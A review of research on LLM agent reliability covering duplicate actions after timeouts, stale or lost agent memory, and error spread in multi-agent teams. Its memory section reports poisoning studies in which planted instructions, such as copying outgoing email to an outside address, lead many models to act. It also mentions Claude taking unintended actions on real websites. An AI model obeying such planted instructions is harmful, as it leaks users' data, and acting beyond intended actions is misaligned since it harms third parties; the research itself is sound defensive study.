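Some operations are idempotent, which means that doing them twice has the same effect as doing them once. Moving a reservation to flight 318 is idempotent, but charging $60 is not. Engineers have three standard remedies for operations like the charge:

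- An idempotency key is a unique label that the caller attaches to a request. If the service receives the same key again, it returns the first result without acting a second time.
- An action ledger is a lasting record of what the agent's program has tried to do. The program opens an entry before it sends a request and closes it once it has confirmation.
- Reconciliation is the check that follows a crash or a lost reply. The program asks the service what happened to each open entry and settles it accordingly.

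Xu built a runtime (the program that carries out an agent's calls) with all three remedies. The study compared it with three simpler versions that have none of the remedies, and with versions that lack one group of safeguards. The tested actions were adding an alert, updating a support ticket and moving a case to its next stage. The ten classes of fault included crashes before and after the action took effect, lost replies, replayed requests, invalid permissions and failed writes to storage. The target service kept its own record of effects because the runtime's ledger may be wrong after these faults.

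Across the 7,513 trials on each platform, the main counts were the same for Windows and Linux:

| Measure | Full version | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated effects after crashes and replays | 0 of 200 | 117 of 200 in each simpler version |
| Orphaned effects, which have no final entry in the ledger | 0 of 170 | 170 of 170 without the ledger |
| Successful recoveries | 300 of 300 | 200 of 300 without the ledger |
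| Ambiguous outcomes after a crash | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 without reconciliation |

The last row shows why suppressing duplicates is different from recovering. The version without reconciliation produced no duplicates, because the target detected repeated keys. But after each of the 100 crashes, the runtime still hadn't established whether its action had taken effect. In the payment example, the customer would pay only once, but the agent couldn't determine whether to go ahead with the flight change. A test that counted only duplicates would not detect this failure to recover.

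The 170 orphaned effects are less informative, because a runtime without a ledger can't record a final entry. The drop in recoveries is better evidence for the ledger, but that version removed four related capabilities at once, so Xu can't tell which of them mattered.

Xu couldn't confirm from the original trials that the injected reply losses and delays had happened, and therefore ran a supplement with better logging. In the supplement, each simpler version repeated an effect in 66 of 100 trials, and the full version did so in none. The figure of 66 depends on the mix of actions. The simpler versions repeated every alert and ticket update but never a case move, because the target rejected moves for any case that had already left its starting stage.

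These safeguards slowed the system. On Linux, the full version completed 42 actions per second, compared with 319 for the simplest version. On Windows, it completed 3, compared with 21. It also marked an action as complete only after storing evidence of it, so when Xu made that storage fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. Rejecting actions with invalid permissions did not measurably slow the system.

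Because Xu replayed recorded model responses, all of this tests the runtime and not the model's judgement.

### What models do after a timeout

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested what models themselves do about such faults, using nine models and 25,930 runs. The agents worked with simulated services for billing, email, support tickets and similar jobs. They could query most services, wait, or ask a simulated human operator, and each task told them to perform every action exactly once. These are the shares of runs in which an action happened more than once:

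| Fault | Six stronger models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| The service acts, but the agent gets a timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
| The service acts, but reports a server error | 8% | 47% |
| The request times out and takes effect 90 seconds later | 56% | 70–71% |
| The network delivers the request twice | 74% | 75% |

The stronger models, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, usually checked whether an action had taken effect before they retried it. This prevents a duplicate if the action has already taken effect, but not if the request is still on its way. In a payment task, for example, the agent finds no charge and sends a second request, and then both go through. When the network delivers a request twice, the agent gets an ordinary success message and has no reason to check.

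Li proves that checking alone can't solve the problem of late requests. Suppose the first request never takes effect. An agent that always finishes the task must then send a second request by some time *T*. Now suppose the first request does take effect, but long after *T*. The agent sees the same things in both cases until the first request takes effect, so it again sends a second request by *T*, and the action happens twice.

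Waiting helps only when the delay has a known limit. With delays fixed at 90 seconds, a program that waited two minutes before checking finished the task without duplicates (exactly-once success) in 99% of runs. When delays varied from 40 seconds to two hours, a program that waited an hour did so in 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 minutes. With idempotency keys available on every action, agents achieved exactly-once success in 92% of runs and took under a minute.

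Offering agents idempotency keys reduced duplicates from 61% to 9% for late requests and from 74% to 7% for double delivery. Agents attached a key in 98% of runs without help from the surrounding program. When they reused the original key for a retry, no duplicates occurred. The remaining late-request duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or created a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the original.

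Some safeguards around the model made results worse. Automatic retries reduced exactly-once success from 72% to 50%, because the program repeated the action before reporting the timeout to the model. Another program told the model that the program would check before any identical retry. GPT-6 Sol then asked the human operator for help less often, and its rate of duplicate actions when requests arrived late rose from 50% to 71%, because the program, like the model, couldn't detect a request still in transit.

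When Li removed the instruction to act exactly once, duplicates on faults that a check could resolve rose from 4% to 7% for the stronger models and from 29% to 51% for the weaker ones. Results from tasks with this instruction may therefore be too optimistic for everyday requests, which seldom include it.

This helps to explain an apparently impressive result from August 2026. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) wrapped an agent's tools in a program that checks before retrying. At the highest fault rate, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 72% to 20% on one task and from 76% to 20% on the other. But they tested only one small model, Gemini Flash-Lite, and prompted the baseline agent to retry without checking. When Li reproduced the checking step, Claude Opus 5.5's overall exactly-once success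 stayed at 77%, and the weakest of the four models tested improved from 59% to 62%.

### When the agent assumes success

Less capable models may make the opposite mistake and never check or retry. In *AGIBenchmark*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models 12 tasks in which the first attempt at a key action returned an ambiguous status. The action had taken effect in only half of the runs.

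With clear replies, the agents completed 70 of 180 runs. With ambiguous replies, they completed 67 of 180 when the action had taken effect, but only 14 of 180 when it had not. The agents received an ambiguous reply in 310 runs, and in 235 of these they neither successfully checked the affected record nor successfully retried the action. In most of those 235 runs, the agent submitted the task as finished. The action had not taken effect in 116 of them, and all 116 failed.

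The test needs both actions that took effect and actions that didn't, with identical replies in both cases. A tester who only hid the replies to successful actions would compare 67 with 70 and conclude that ambiguity does almost no harm. Testing only actions that never took effect would make blind retries look safe.

### What tools tell the agent's program

An agent's program must be told that a tool accepts idempotency keys before it can use one. MCP lets a tool server attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool, including whether repeated calls are safe. The hints don't provide a key, a way to check whether an action happened, or a way to undo it.

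In July 2026, Trofimov and Novikov collected the hints for 98,291 tools from the servers they could reach in the official MCP registry. One publisher supplied 45% of the tools and filled in all four hints on each. Of the remaining tools, 47% had no hints, so a program can't rely on the standard hints to find out which actions are safe to retry. The census doesn't show how many tools accept keys, since a tool can list a key among its ordinary inputs.

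### When the facts change during the task

Even if every reply arrives, the agent's information can go out of date before it acts. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a clinic-booking site that moved a session after the agent had opened the page showing the old location. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 16 tasks when the site showed nothing extra at the confirmation step, in 2 with a reminder to check and a link to the source, and in 15 when the confirmation step showed the current location.

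The location changed in all three conditions, so the experiment measures how much the display helps, not how much harm the change does. Still, showing the current value worked much better than the reminder, which suggests showing the flight agent the current departure time just before it books, instead of only telling it to check.

In a second experiment, an insurance policy's limit changed before the agent approved a claim. This time Claude Opus 5 looked up the policy again without being told to, and it succeeded in all ten tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in one of ten, or nine of ten when the approval page showed the current policy. Whether a model rechecks a value evidently depends on the task as well as the model, so neither experiment alone would have been a good guide to how Opus 5 behaves.

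In such a test, the injector must change the location after the agent opens the page, because otherwise the agent never sees an outdated value. EnvOS therefore triggers the change only after the site has served the old value, and separately records whether the page reached the model.

### When familiar methods stop working

A change in how the environment works can be harder to handle than a change in one value. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StressWeb*, tested eight models on 149 tasks across ten artificial websites. The scores below are averages across the models, and count the intermediate and final checkpoints that agents passed:

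| Website | Checkpoints passed |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 54% |
| Redundant or misleading page code | 50% |
| Distorted layout | 46% |
| Clicks and typing randomly fail | 46% |
| Pop-ups interrupt the task | 43% |
| Some buttons need a double click, and the page says so | 31% |
| Some buttons need a double click, without notice | 26% |

Random failures lowered the success rate by only 8 percentage points, although each action had a 35% chance of failing, probably because clicking again often works. The double-click rule lowered it by 28 points when unannounced and by 23 even when the page explained the rule. The limit of 100 steps per run may account for part of this drop. Agents averaged 91 steps under the unannounced rule, compared with 62 on the unchanged sites, so many probably reached the limit. Computer science students completed every task, in about eight steps on average. The models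 tested, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, now have stronger successors.

Bai and colleagues chose their changes in advance. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, instead derived them from agents' own solutions to command-line tasks:

1. Let a model solve the task, and list what its solution takes for granted, for example that it can write to a certain folder.
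2. Change the environment so that one of these assumptions is false.
3. Keep the changed task only if the original reference solution now fails, an adapted one works, and the model can still solve it at least once.

The change is in place from the start, but the agent discovers it only while working. On the Terminal-Bench 2 benchmark, GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 88.8% to 79.7% and GPT-5.4 mini's from 75.9% to 46.6%. Agents recovered a substantial part of the loss when they were told what had changed, so a large part of their difficulty was working out what was wrong.

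These drops don't show how much an ordinary software update would hurt, because step 3 removes changes that do no harm. The comparison also probably favours GPT-5.5, because it was the model that had to solve each changed task in step 3.

### Network faults and live websites

A page refresh may be enough to recover from a network fault, but early web agents often didn't try one. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) placed a proxy between the browser and the website that could delay pages or replace them with error messages. With network errors, the success rate of an agent based on GPT-4o fell from 42% to 2% on WebVoyager, a set of tasks on popular websites. Instructing the agent to refresh after such errors raised it to 41%. The same instruction didn't help a different GPT-4o agent on REAL, a benchmark of imitation websites. That agent's success rate was 17% without faults, 4.5% with network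 errors, and 3.6% with network errors and the instruction. GPT-4o is now an old model, but the different results show why a remedy shouldn't be judged on one benchmark.

WebVoyager uses live websites. The proxy changes only what the agent sees, so the injected fault doesn't affect the sites, but the agent's own requests can still reach them. This matters little if the task is to look up a price. But a test of lost payment replies requires the service to process the payment, so on a real service each mistaken retry would charge a real card.

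The tester also can't predict everything an agent will do when its usual method fails. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Undoing an action may not be enough, because other people may already have responded to it. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of a supplier that acts on an offer before the agent withdraws it.

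Such tests therefore belong in contained environments, with simulated services, invented customers and no access to the live internet. Kara and colleagues likewise intend their proxy for research testbeds, not arbitrary live systems. Containment also improves measurement. Because Li controlled the services, the grader could count every charge and email, including duplicates that the agent later reversed. A simulated clock also let Li test two-hour delays without waiting for them.

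## What happens when an agent's memory is missing, stale or false?

In the flight example, the agent saved a note with the wrong departure time and later ordered a taxi too late. For that to happen, the agent had to write the note, the memory system had to keep it, a later search had to find it, and the agent had to rely on it. Each stage has its own faults:

| Stage | Fault | Example |
|---|---|---|
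| Writing | The entry never reaches the store | The agent moves the customer to flight 318, but the note about it doesn't save |
| Storing | The entry is out of date or altered | A note lists a gold membership that has lapsed |
| Retrieving | The search returns the wrong entry, or none | The agent looks up a seat preference and gets another passenger's |
| Using | The agent misuses a correct entry | The agent reads that the customer can't fly before noon, and books a 9:00 flight |

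In some memory systems, the language model saves notes by calling a tool, while in others a separate program monitors the conversation and writes them, as Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) describe in *Hidden in Memory*. Many systems then retrieve the entries most similar to the new request. Others give the model every entry, which rules out retrieval faults but leaves the model with more to sort through.

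A fault at one stage can look like a fault at another. If the agent fails to save a new departure time, the old one stays in memory as a stale entry. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a document contains payment instructions that expire on June 30. The agent saves the instructions without the date, and on July 13 it pays an obsolete account. The entry was incomplete when the agent wrote it and hasn't changed since.

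*Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) describes an accidental test of lost writes. Because of a bug, the memory tool accepted each save but discarded the content and kept only a label. GPT-5.1 followed a harmful instruction from its memory in all 10 runs with the tool repaired, and in none of 10 when Leong put the bug back the same day. Because the lost write had made the model look safe, testers should read the stored entry back instead of counting calls to the save tool.

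### Why a test needs several sessions

A lost write often does no harm in the session where it occurs, because the information is still in the conversation. The agent needs the note only when the customer comes back. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar delay with false entries, which the agent may write in one session and act on weeks later, so checking either session alone can't reveal both events.

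Memory errors also spread to new entries. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, describe how a faulty record can lead to a wrong claim, a wrong tool call and further notes based on both. Deleting the original record leaves those notes in place. In one study that Lin and colleagues review, an agent built new skills from its earlier work. Removing the harmful skills recovered little of the lost performance, but also removing everything derived from them recovered more.

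Leong used four sessions. In the first, the agent reads a document and saves an instruction from it. Two unrelated sessions follow, and the fourth contains a task the instruction applies to. The conversation history is cleared between sessions, because otherwise the agent could find the instruction there without using its memory.

Even this design let agents go back to the source documents. In a larger experiment with nine open-weight models, agents searched the documents again during the unrelated sessions in 1,480 of 2,520 runs, so memory alone can't explain what they did in those runs. A tester who wants to isolate memory should remove the documents after the first session.

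How an agent reacts to missing memory can depend on how the loss appears to it. When Leong removed the tool for reading memory, GPT-5.1 searched the documents, found the harmful instruction again and followed it in 74 of 99 runs. When the tool remained but reported that it had found no stored value, the model never searched the documents or followed the instruction in 210 runs. Searching was harmful here, but an agent that has lost a note about a flight should search for it. These runs predate the repair of the memory tool, so the exact rates are uncertain.

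### Failures with a correct memory

An agent can fail even if every entry in its memory is correct. In September 2026 Meng, Tang and colleagues presented a method for finding such failures, U-Fuzz, in *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (2026). It works as follows:

1. Copy the memory after a long conversation, and choose a question about its contents.
2. Change either the question or the memory, and check that the change is valid before running the test.
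3. Run the original and changed versions on separate copies.
4. Compare the results with the effect that the change should have had.
5. If the changed version retrieved new entries, or the same entries in a new order, keep it as a starting point for further changes.

The method uses six kinds of change:

| Change | Example | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the question | Shorten a question about where Emma lives | The same answer |
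| Ask about another stored fact | Ask where Bob lives | Bob's home |
| Ask about something not in memory | Ask for a project's budget code | No answer |
| Update a fact | Emma moves from Chicago to Seattle | Seattle |
| Delete a fact | Remove the record of Emma's home | No answer |
| Change an unrelated fact | Add that Bob prefers skiing | The same answer |

This is fuzzing, since the questions and updates are all ordinary and nothing in the memory is faulty. Step 5 works the same way whether or not the agent failed, so the search doesn't depend on the answer key.

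Meng and colleagues tested four memory systems on two benchmarks of long conversations. These are the distinct failures they found in 8,000 runs on one of them, LoCoMo, averaged over three repetitions:

| Memory system | Random changes | Best other method | U-Fuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 12.7 | 27.7 | 45.3 |
| A-Mem | 21.7 | 35.7 | 73.3 |
| Graphiti | 18.7 | 30.3 | 62.0 |
| MemOS | 15.0 | 30.0 | 53.7 |

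On the other benchmark, LongMemEval-S, U-Fuzz found between 40 and 66 failures in 4,000 runs, again more than any other method.

These counts include each distinct failure only once, and the search favours unfamiliar behaviour, so 45 failures in 8,000 runs doesn't mean that the agent fails 0.6% of the time. Some of the recorded failures may also be harmless, which in dependability terms makes them errors that haven't led to a failure. For example, after an update, U-Fuzz records a failure if the old entry ranks above the new one, even if the agent then gives the right answer.

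Retrieving each memory entry only once misses many failures. On Mem0, a method that targeted only unvisited entries reached 59% of them and found about 28 failures. U-Fuzz reached 62% and found 45, because it also targeted new retrieval patterns among entries it had already reached. Changing only the questions found more failures than changing only the memory in three of the systems, but not in Graphiti, which stores memories as a graph that updates can rearrange.

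U-Fuzz also outperformed two simpler methods when it had access only to the final answers of agents based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But without seeing the retrieved entries, a tester can't tell whether the agent found the wrong entry or misused the right one.

### When new facts make old memories wrong

Memories often go out of date without anyone saying so. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who cycles to work every day and later mentions a broken leg. An assistant that recommends a cycling route the next week has missed the connection. The benchmark has 400 such scenarios with three questions each. The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2% of the questions correctly and GPT-5.4 answered 15.7%, though both models now have successors.

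The wording of the question strongly affected whether Gemini noticed that a fact had changed. When a later remark implied a new value for the same fact, such as the user's home city, Gemini recognised the change in 92% of cases when asked directly whether the old information still held. It corrected the mistake in only 30% of cases when the question was worded as if the old information were still true. When the change affected the old fact indirectly, as with the broken leg, the figures were 69% and 14%.

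Retrieval can't explain Gemini's mistakes, because the model received the conversations directly instead of searching a memory store. Retrieval also wasn't the main problem for LightMem, a memory system running on the older GPT-4o mini. For questions that assumed the old information, LightMem retrieved the new evidence in 77.5% of cases, but 99% of the answers in those cases were still wrong. Better similarity search wouldn't fix this because, as *PACMI* (2026) points out, a stale entry can remain highly relevant to the request.

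Some of the benchmark's scenarios are debatable. In one, a user who has settled in Portland later finds a scorpion in a boot during relentless dry heat. The assistant is supposed to infer that the user no longer lives in Portland, but a careful person might think the user was on holiday.

### False memories that an adversary plants

Attack studies provide the most detailed measurements of each stage. Chen and colleagues ran 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent program, memory system and model. The models were DeepSeek V4 Pro, MiniMax M3 and GPT-5.5. On average, the false content got this far:

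| Stage | Share of all cases | Share of cases that passed the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| The memory system accepts a write | 91.1% | |
| The false content is in memory afterwards | 84.2% | 92% |
| A later task retrieves it | 76.1% | 90% |
| It influences the agent's decisions | 53.7% | 71% |
| The expected harm follows | 50.3% | 94% |

The largest drop comes between retrieving the entry and using it. An agent can therefore store a false entry without acting on it, but that doesn't necessarily mean it rejected the entry.

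Leong tested 29 hosted models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026. The planted instruction was to copy outgoing email to an outside address. Eighteen models did so at least once, seven of them in at least nine runs out of ten. Three others usually stored the address but never sent anything to it, until Leong changed the final task:

| Model | Address in memory | Acted when asked for a draft | Acted when asked to send an email |
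|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 5 of 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 6 of 20 |

The original task was only to draft an email, and it supplied no content. The three models sent one email in 120 runs, so the instruction had almost no chance to take effect. In the revised task, the agent was given the content and told to send the email. A tester who had stopped at the first task would have wrongly concluded that the models resisted the instruction, when the fault was dormant.

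Whether the agent acted also varied with what it had written in its memory. With the revised task, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 acted in 11 of the 17 runs in which they had stored a plain instruction, but in none of the 23 runs in which they had stored a warning, a note to verify the instruction first, or no address. The wording may not have caused this difference, since a more cautious run might produce both a cautious note and a cautious action.

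Agents also retrieve a planted memory mostly when a later request is related to it. Pulipaka and colleagues found that agents built on six models retrieved one for 90% to 98% of related requests but only 3% to 18% of unrelated ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was protected mostly at the writing stage. When it controlled its own memory, it stored only 6.5% of the false memories designed to cause a later action. But when the researchers put such memories in the store, it acted on 60% of those retrieved for a related request.

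Simple false facts had less effect in a quiz experiment in *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents* (Sakib and Das, 2026). False entries changed 7.8% of 1,064 answers. The rate was at most 0.9% in any subject for GPT-5.4 mini, but between 17% and 34% for the much older Phi3-14B. These figures include every changed answer, so some changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

### From stage rates to an end-to-end rate

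Suppose an agent stores a false entry in 80% of cases, retrieves it in 50% of those, and acts on it in 50% of the cases where it retrieves it. The end-to-end rate is

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.20, or 20%

A study that reported only the last stage would give 50%. Lin and colleagues cite an attack that succeeded 76.6% of the time when the agent retrieved the entry, but 35.6% overall, so the agent must have retrieved the entry in about 46% of cases.

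The 20% applies to one later session, but the agent can retrieve a stored entry in every session that follows. If it has an independent 25% chance of retrieving the entry and acting on it in each session, the probability that it does so at least once in four sessions is 0.8 × (1 − 0.75⁴), or about 55%. As the number of sessions grows, the probability approaches 80%, the share of cases in which the agent stored the entry.

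### Does it matter whether the false entry was an accident?

A memory system retrieves two entries with the same text and labels equally often, and a model treats them the same way, whoever wrote them. A tester who studies only retrieval and use can therefore put a false entry directly into the store, and the result will apply to both accidents and attacks. For example, the payment instructions without an expiry date would do the same damage if a genuine supplier had sent them.

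Attacks and accidents differ at the point when false content is written to memory. Agents may refuse to save content that looks suspicious. Claude Opus 4.5 saved nothing in Leong's ten runs, and in eight of them it said it would not save the instruction. An outdated departure time gives an agent no such reason to refuse. But an adversary can choose the most harmful content and word it so that later requests will retrieve it. Attack success rates are therefore neither an estimate of the damage from accidents nor an upper limit on it.

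Attacks on memory have received much more attention than accidental faults. Chen and colleagues compare their benchmark with 12 earlier evaluations of memory security. Lin and colleagues list 12 earlier surveys, and only three explicitly cover unintended memory problems. The main evidence on accidental faults is STALE's 400 scenarios and the failures that U-Fuzz found. Wang and colleagues built 150 cases with planted, stale, misattributed and distorted memories, but each case starts after the agent has failed and someone has identified the faulty entry, so the cases measure how well a repair works and can't show how often such entries cause failures.

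Researchers have studied lost writes the least, and the clearest result comes from Leong's bug. Some have deleted conversation history in multi-agent systems, but that tests memory only within a single task. None of these studies measured how often memory faults occur in ordinary use.

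## How far do a planner's errors and bad messages between agents spread?

An agent that rereads a false note it wrote earlier carries the error from one task into the next. In a team of agents, an error can also spread within a single task, because each agent works from what another has written.

Suppose the airline splits the flight change among three agents. A planner reads the customer's request and writes a list of steps, a searcher finds flights, and a booker changes the reservation. If the planner leaves out "after 17:00", the searcher returns Friday's earliest flight with a free seat and the booker books it. A reviewer who compares the booking with the plan will approve it, because both agents followed the plan. Only a reviewer who can also read the customer's request could notice the mistake.

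The arrangement of the agents largely determines who can see what, and who can send work back:

| Arrangement | How messages travel | What could catch the missing constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Each agent passes its output to the next | A later agent, if it can also see the request |
| Flat | Agents exchange messages in both directions | Any agent that questions the plan |
| Hierarchical | One agent directs others or judges their answers | A judge who compares several answers |
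| Looped | A checker sends faulty work back for another attempt | The checker, if it recognises the error |

Many systems combine these arrangements.

Errors also tend to enter early. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* traces 95 failures of multi-agent systems that occurred without injected faults. Most began with a wrong decision or an invented fact about the state of the task. In most of the failed runs, the record contained evidence that would have stopped the error, but no agent used it. Agents detected a problem in a third of the runs but never removed the wrong information.

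### Broken plans and missing constraints

The most detailed experiments on planner faults come from MAS-FIRE, in which Jia and colleagues injected 15 types of fault into three systems. They ran each system with GPT-5 and with DeepSeek-V3, both of which newer models have since overtaken. Each system did a different job:

- MetaGPT writes programs. Its agents work one after another, like departments in a software company, but they share a pool of messages.
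- Table-Critic answers questions about tables. A judge checks each answer and sends mistakes back for correction.
- Camel shops on an imitation website. One agent gives instructions and the other carries them out.

These are the robustness scores of the pipeline and the review loop, meaning the share of tasks passed in a clean run that the system also passed with the fault:

| Fault | MetaGPT (pipeline) | Table-Critic (loop) |
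|---|---|---|
| A plan that can't be carried out | 44–56% | Above 89% |
| Two conflicting roles for one agent | 24–32% | 79–91% |
| A contradictory or vague request | 14% or less | 17–41% |
| An order to trust another agent, plus errors in that agent's work | 0% | 6–71% |

The injector made plans unworkable by adding steps that depended on each other in a circle, or tools that didn't exist. In MetaGPT, one such step could stop every later step. MetaGPT's score was 44% with DeepSeek-V3 and 56% with GPT-5. Table-Critic's agents usually found the flaw and corrected the plan.

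A missing constraint did much less damage to MetaGPT, which scored above 90%. Jia and colleagues credit the message pool, where later agents could look up what the plan had left out. Camel has no such pool and scored about 67%. This comparison is weak because Camel passed only 33% to 38% of its tasks even when no faults were injected, so ordinary variation between runs could account for the whole loss.

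Contradictory and vague requests hurt both systems badly, since no agent had a correct version of the request to work from. Some of these failures are debatable, because the sensible response to a vague request is to ask what the user wants, and some agents recognised the problem but had no way to ask.

The communication faults did little harm, and MetaGPT scored above 93% on all of them. But these faults affected only how messages were delivered, not their contents, and MetaGPT has ordinary code that removes duplicates and filters messages by role. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, the injector also withheld messages, removed parts of them or corrupted their contents, and 80% of the 15,882 faulted runs failed.

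Jia and colleagues conclude that looped designs neutralise over 40% of the faults that make linear ones collapse. Their main evidence is a gap of about 45 points between Table-Critic and MetaGPT on planning faults. But the two systems also differ in task, number of agents and type of plan. A circular dependency might make a programming project fail but have little effect on answering a question about a table. To isolate the effect of the loop, testers would have to remove the judge from Table-Critic, or add one to MetaGPT, and rerun the same tasks.

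### When an agent obeys a corrupted instruction

In MAS-FIRE, GPT-5 did far worse than DeepSeek-V3, a weaker model, under the "blind trust" fault, which told Table-Critic's judge to trust an agent whose reasoning contained injected errors. Table-Critic's robustness score was 71% with DeepSeek-V3 and 6% with GPT-5. Each model was tested on hundreds of tasks, so the gap is too large to be chance.

Jia and colleagues attribute it to GPT-5's stricter obedience. This explanation is plausible, but the figure they report doesn't independently support it. They say the judge accepted the faulty reasoning in about 93.68% of failed cases. That is exactly 100% minus the 6.32% score, so it is probably just the overall failure rate.

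Whether GPT-5 lacked robustness depends on whether one evaluates the whole system or only the judge. The system failed because it gave wrong answers, but the judge followed its instructions. An operator can have good reasons to switch off a check, such as another program having already verified the answers, and would then want the judge to comply. DeepSeek-V3's judge disobeyed and happened to be right. If it tends to follow instructions loosely, it might also ignore a valid one, such as never to change a reservation without the customer's consent.

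The experiment can't distinguish a judge that recognised a bad instruction from one that is poor at following instructions. Testers could tell them apart by giving the judge valid but unusual instructions and counting how often it obeys. They would also need to count how many of the same errors each model catches without the order to trust.

A judge could also pass the answer on as told and still be useful by adding that it appears to be wrong. Jia and colleagues recommend that agents flag such inconsistencies, but their robustness score counts only correct final answers, so a warning that nobody acted on would not raise the score.

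### Which arrangement holds up best?

In an earlier study, *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025; first released in August 2024) compared hierarchical, flat and linear arrangements of agents. They tested six systems with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now very old models. They made one agent faulty at a time, either by rewriting its instructions so that it would make subtle mistakes or by replacing a fifth of the lines or sentences in its messages with wrong ones. On a scale of 0 to 100, average performance fell by 5.5 points in hierarchical systems, 10.5 in flat ones and 23.7 in linear ones.

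Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchical result to the top agent, which receives several answers to the same sub-task and can compare a bad one with good ones. In a pipeline, the next agent receives only the bad answer.

The exact ranking may not be reliable, because only two systems represented each arrangement. One linear and one flat system handled only programming, where faults did the most damage (22.6 points, compared with 4.7 in translation), while both hierarchical systems handled all four tasks. The paper's conclusion also gives different figures for hierarchical systems, 12.1% and 9.2% for the two injection methods, which would put them level with flat ones.

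Huang and colleagues also found that a fault did more harm in an agent that assigns work than in one that carries it out. On programming problems, MetaGPT scored 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty engineer. Camel scored 25.3 with a faulty instructing agent and 29.3 with a faulty assistant. With 164 problems, each gap is no more than about one standard error if the runs are independent, so the evidence is only suggestive.

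Some injected errors helped. In one case, a Camel agent had written a Fibonacci function with a mistake in it, and the injector added a second, more obvious one. The other agent noticed the injected mistake and asked for a correction, and the rewrite fixed both. But in all six systems, a code comment claiming that a bug had been corrected could lead agents to accept code that still contained it.

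Later work confirms that pipelines are fragile. AgentChaos, which Tan, Sun and colleagues published in August 2026, corrupts the language model's replies before they reach the agents. Its code repository, IntelligentDDS's *AgentChaos*, describes how the researchers rebuilt every system on one toolkit. They gave four of the systems the same benchmarks, which avoids MAS-FIRE's problem of a different task for each system. These are the average drops in success rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, in percentage points:

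| System | Arrangement | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Seed 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapCoder | Pipeline | 48.6 | 49.3 | 46.5 | 46.8 |
| MAD | Debate | 24.2 | 18.3 | 17.7 | 19.1 |
| AutoGen | Conversation | 19.4 | 21.4 | 15.4 | 20.0 |
| EvoMAC | Repeated revision | 18.5 | 23.5 | 19.9 | 20.6 |

The pipeline ranked last with all four models, but the rest of the ranking varied, contrary to the claim on the project's web page, AgentChaos' *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment*, that the ranking is identical across all four. EvoMAC lost the least with Claude Sonnet 4.5 but the second most, after the pipeline, with each of the other models. MAD, one of the two hierarchical systems in Huang and colleagues' study, did no better overall here than AutoGen or EvoMAC.

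The arrangement may not explain all of the pipeline's losses. MapCoder has five agents and AutoGen has two, and some settings corrupt each reply with 30% probability, so a system that calls the model more often gets more faults.

*When Messages Go Wrong* compares agent arrangements on the same 100 tasks with the same three models, and its ranking appears to contradict the earlier one. With communication faults, the flat system succeeded in 53.0% of runs, the sequential one in 3.3% and the hierarchical one in 3.2%.

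Most of the contradiction comes from what the labels mean. This hierarchical system has a supervisor with a single worker, so there are no competing answers to compare. The flat system is a pipeline with one extra connection, which carries the worker's evidence directly to the agent that makes the final decision. If the injector blocks the evidence on its way to the verifier, the evidence still reaches that agent by the direct route. For this fault, the flat system's success rate was 66.5 points higher than the sequential system's. For faults that occurred before the two routes split, such as a lost request to the worker, the difference was less than one point.

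Across both studies, an independent second route to the missing information seems to matter more than how the agents are organised. Lineage-driven fault injection rests on the same principle, that a system tolerates a fault only if it has another way to reach the right result. This also explains why the other two systems did so badly, since a pipeline has little chance of recovering once its only connection is cut. The scoring was also strict, and one run with a correct answer counted as a failure because the evidence behind it was incomplete.

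Switching to a flat arrangement rescued 19% to 27% of failed runs, while changing the model rescued at most 4.5%. But the second route has to be unaffected by the fault, because sending another copy of corrupted evidence only repeats the error. When the fault reached every route in a follow-up test, all 18 runs of the flat system failed.

A tester who checks only the final results can also miss errors that have already spread. In another follow-up, the flat system completed every faulted task, but in 97.2% of the runs an agent had accepted wrong evidence.

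### A reply that stops too soon

Most of the faults described so far alter a plan or a message after an agent has written it. AgentChaos intervenes one step earlier, between the model's provider and the agent, so it can imitate a faulty model service without changing the agent's code. It has 65 settings. Of these, 48 combine one of six fault types with one of two targets (the text of a reply or a tool call) and one of four patterns: once, on every call, on each call with a 30% probability, or on the first three calls. Another nine vary the position of the fault, and the remaining eight are compound scenarios.

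Server errors and timeouts looked the most serious, but other faults did more harm because agents often retried after an error or a timeout. A truncated reply can look complete. If only the first two steps of the planner's six-step plan arrive, the next agent carries them out as if they were the whole plan.

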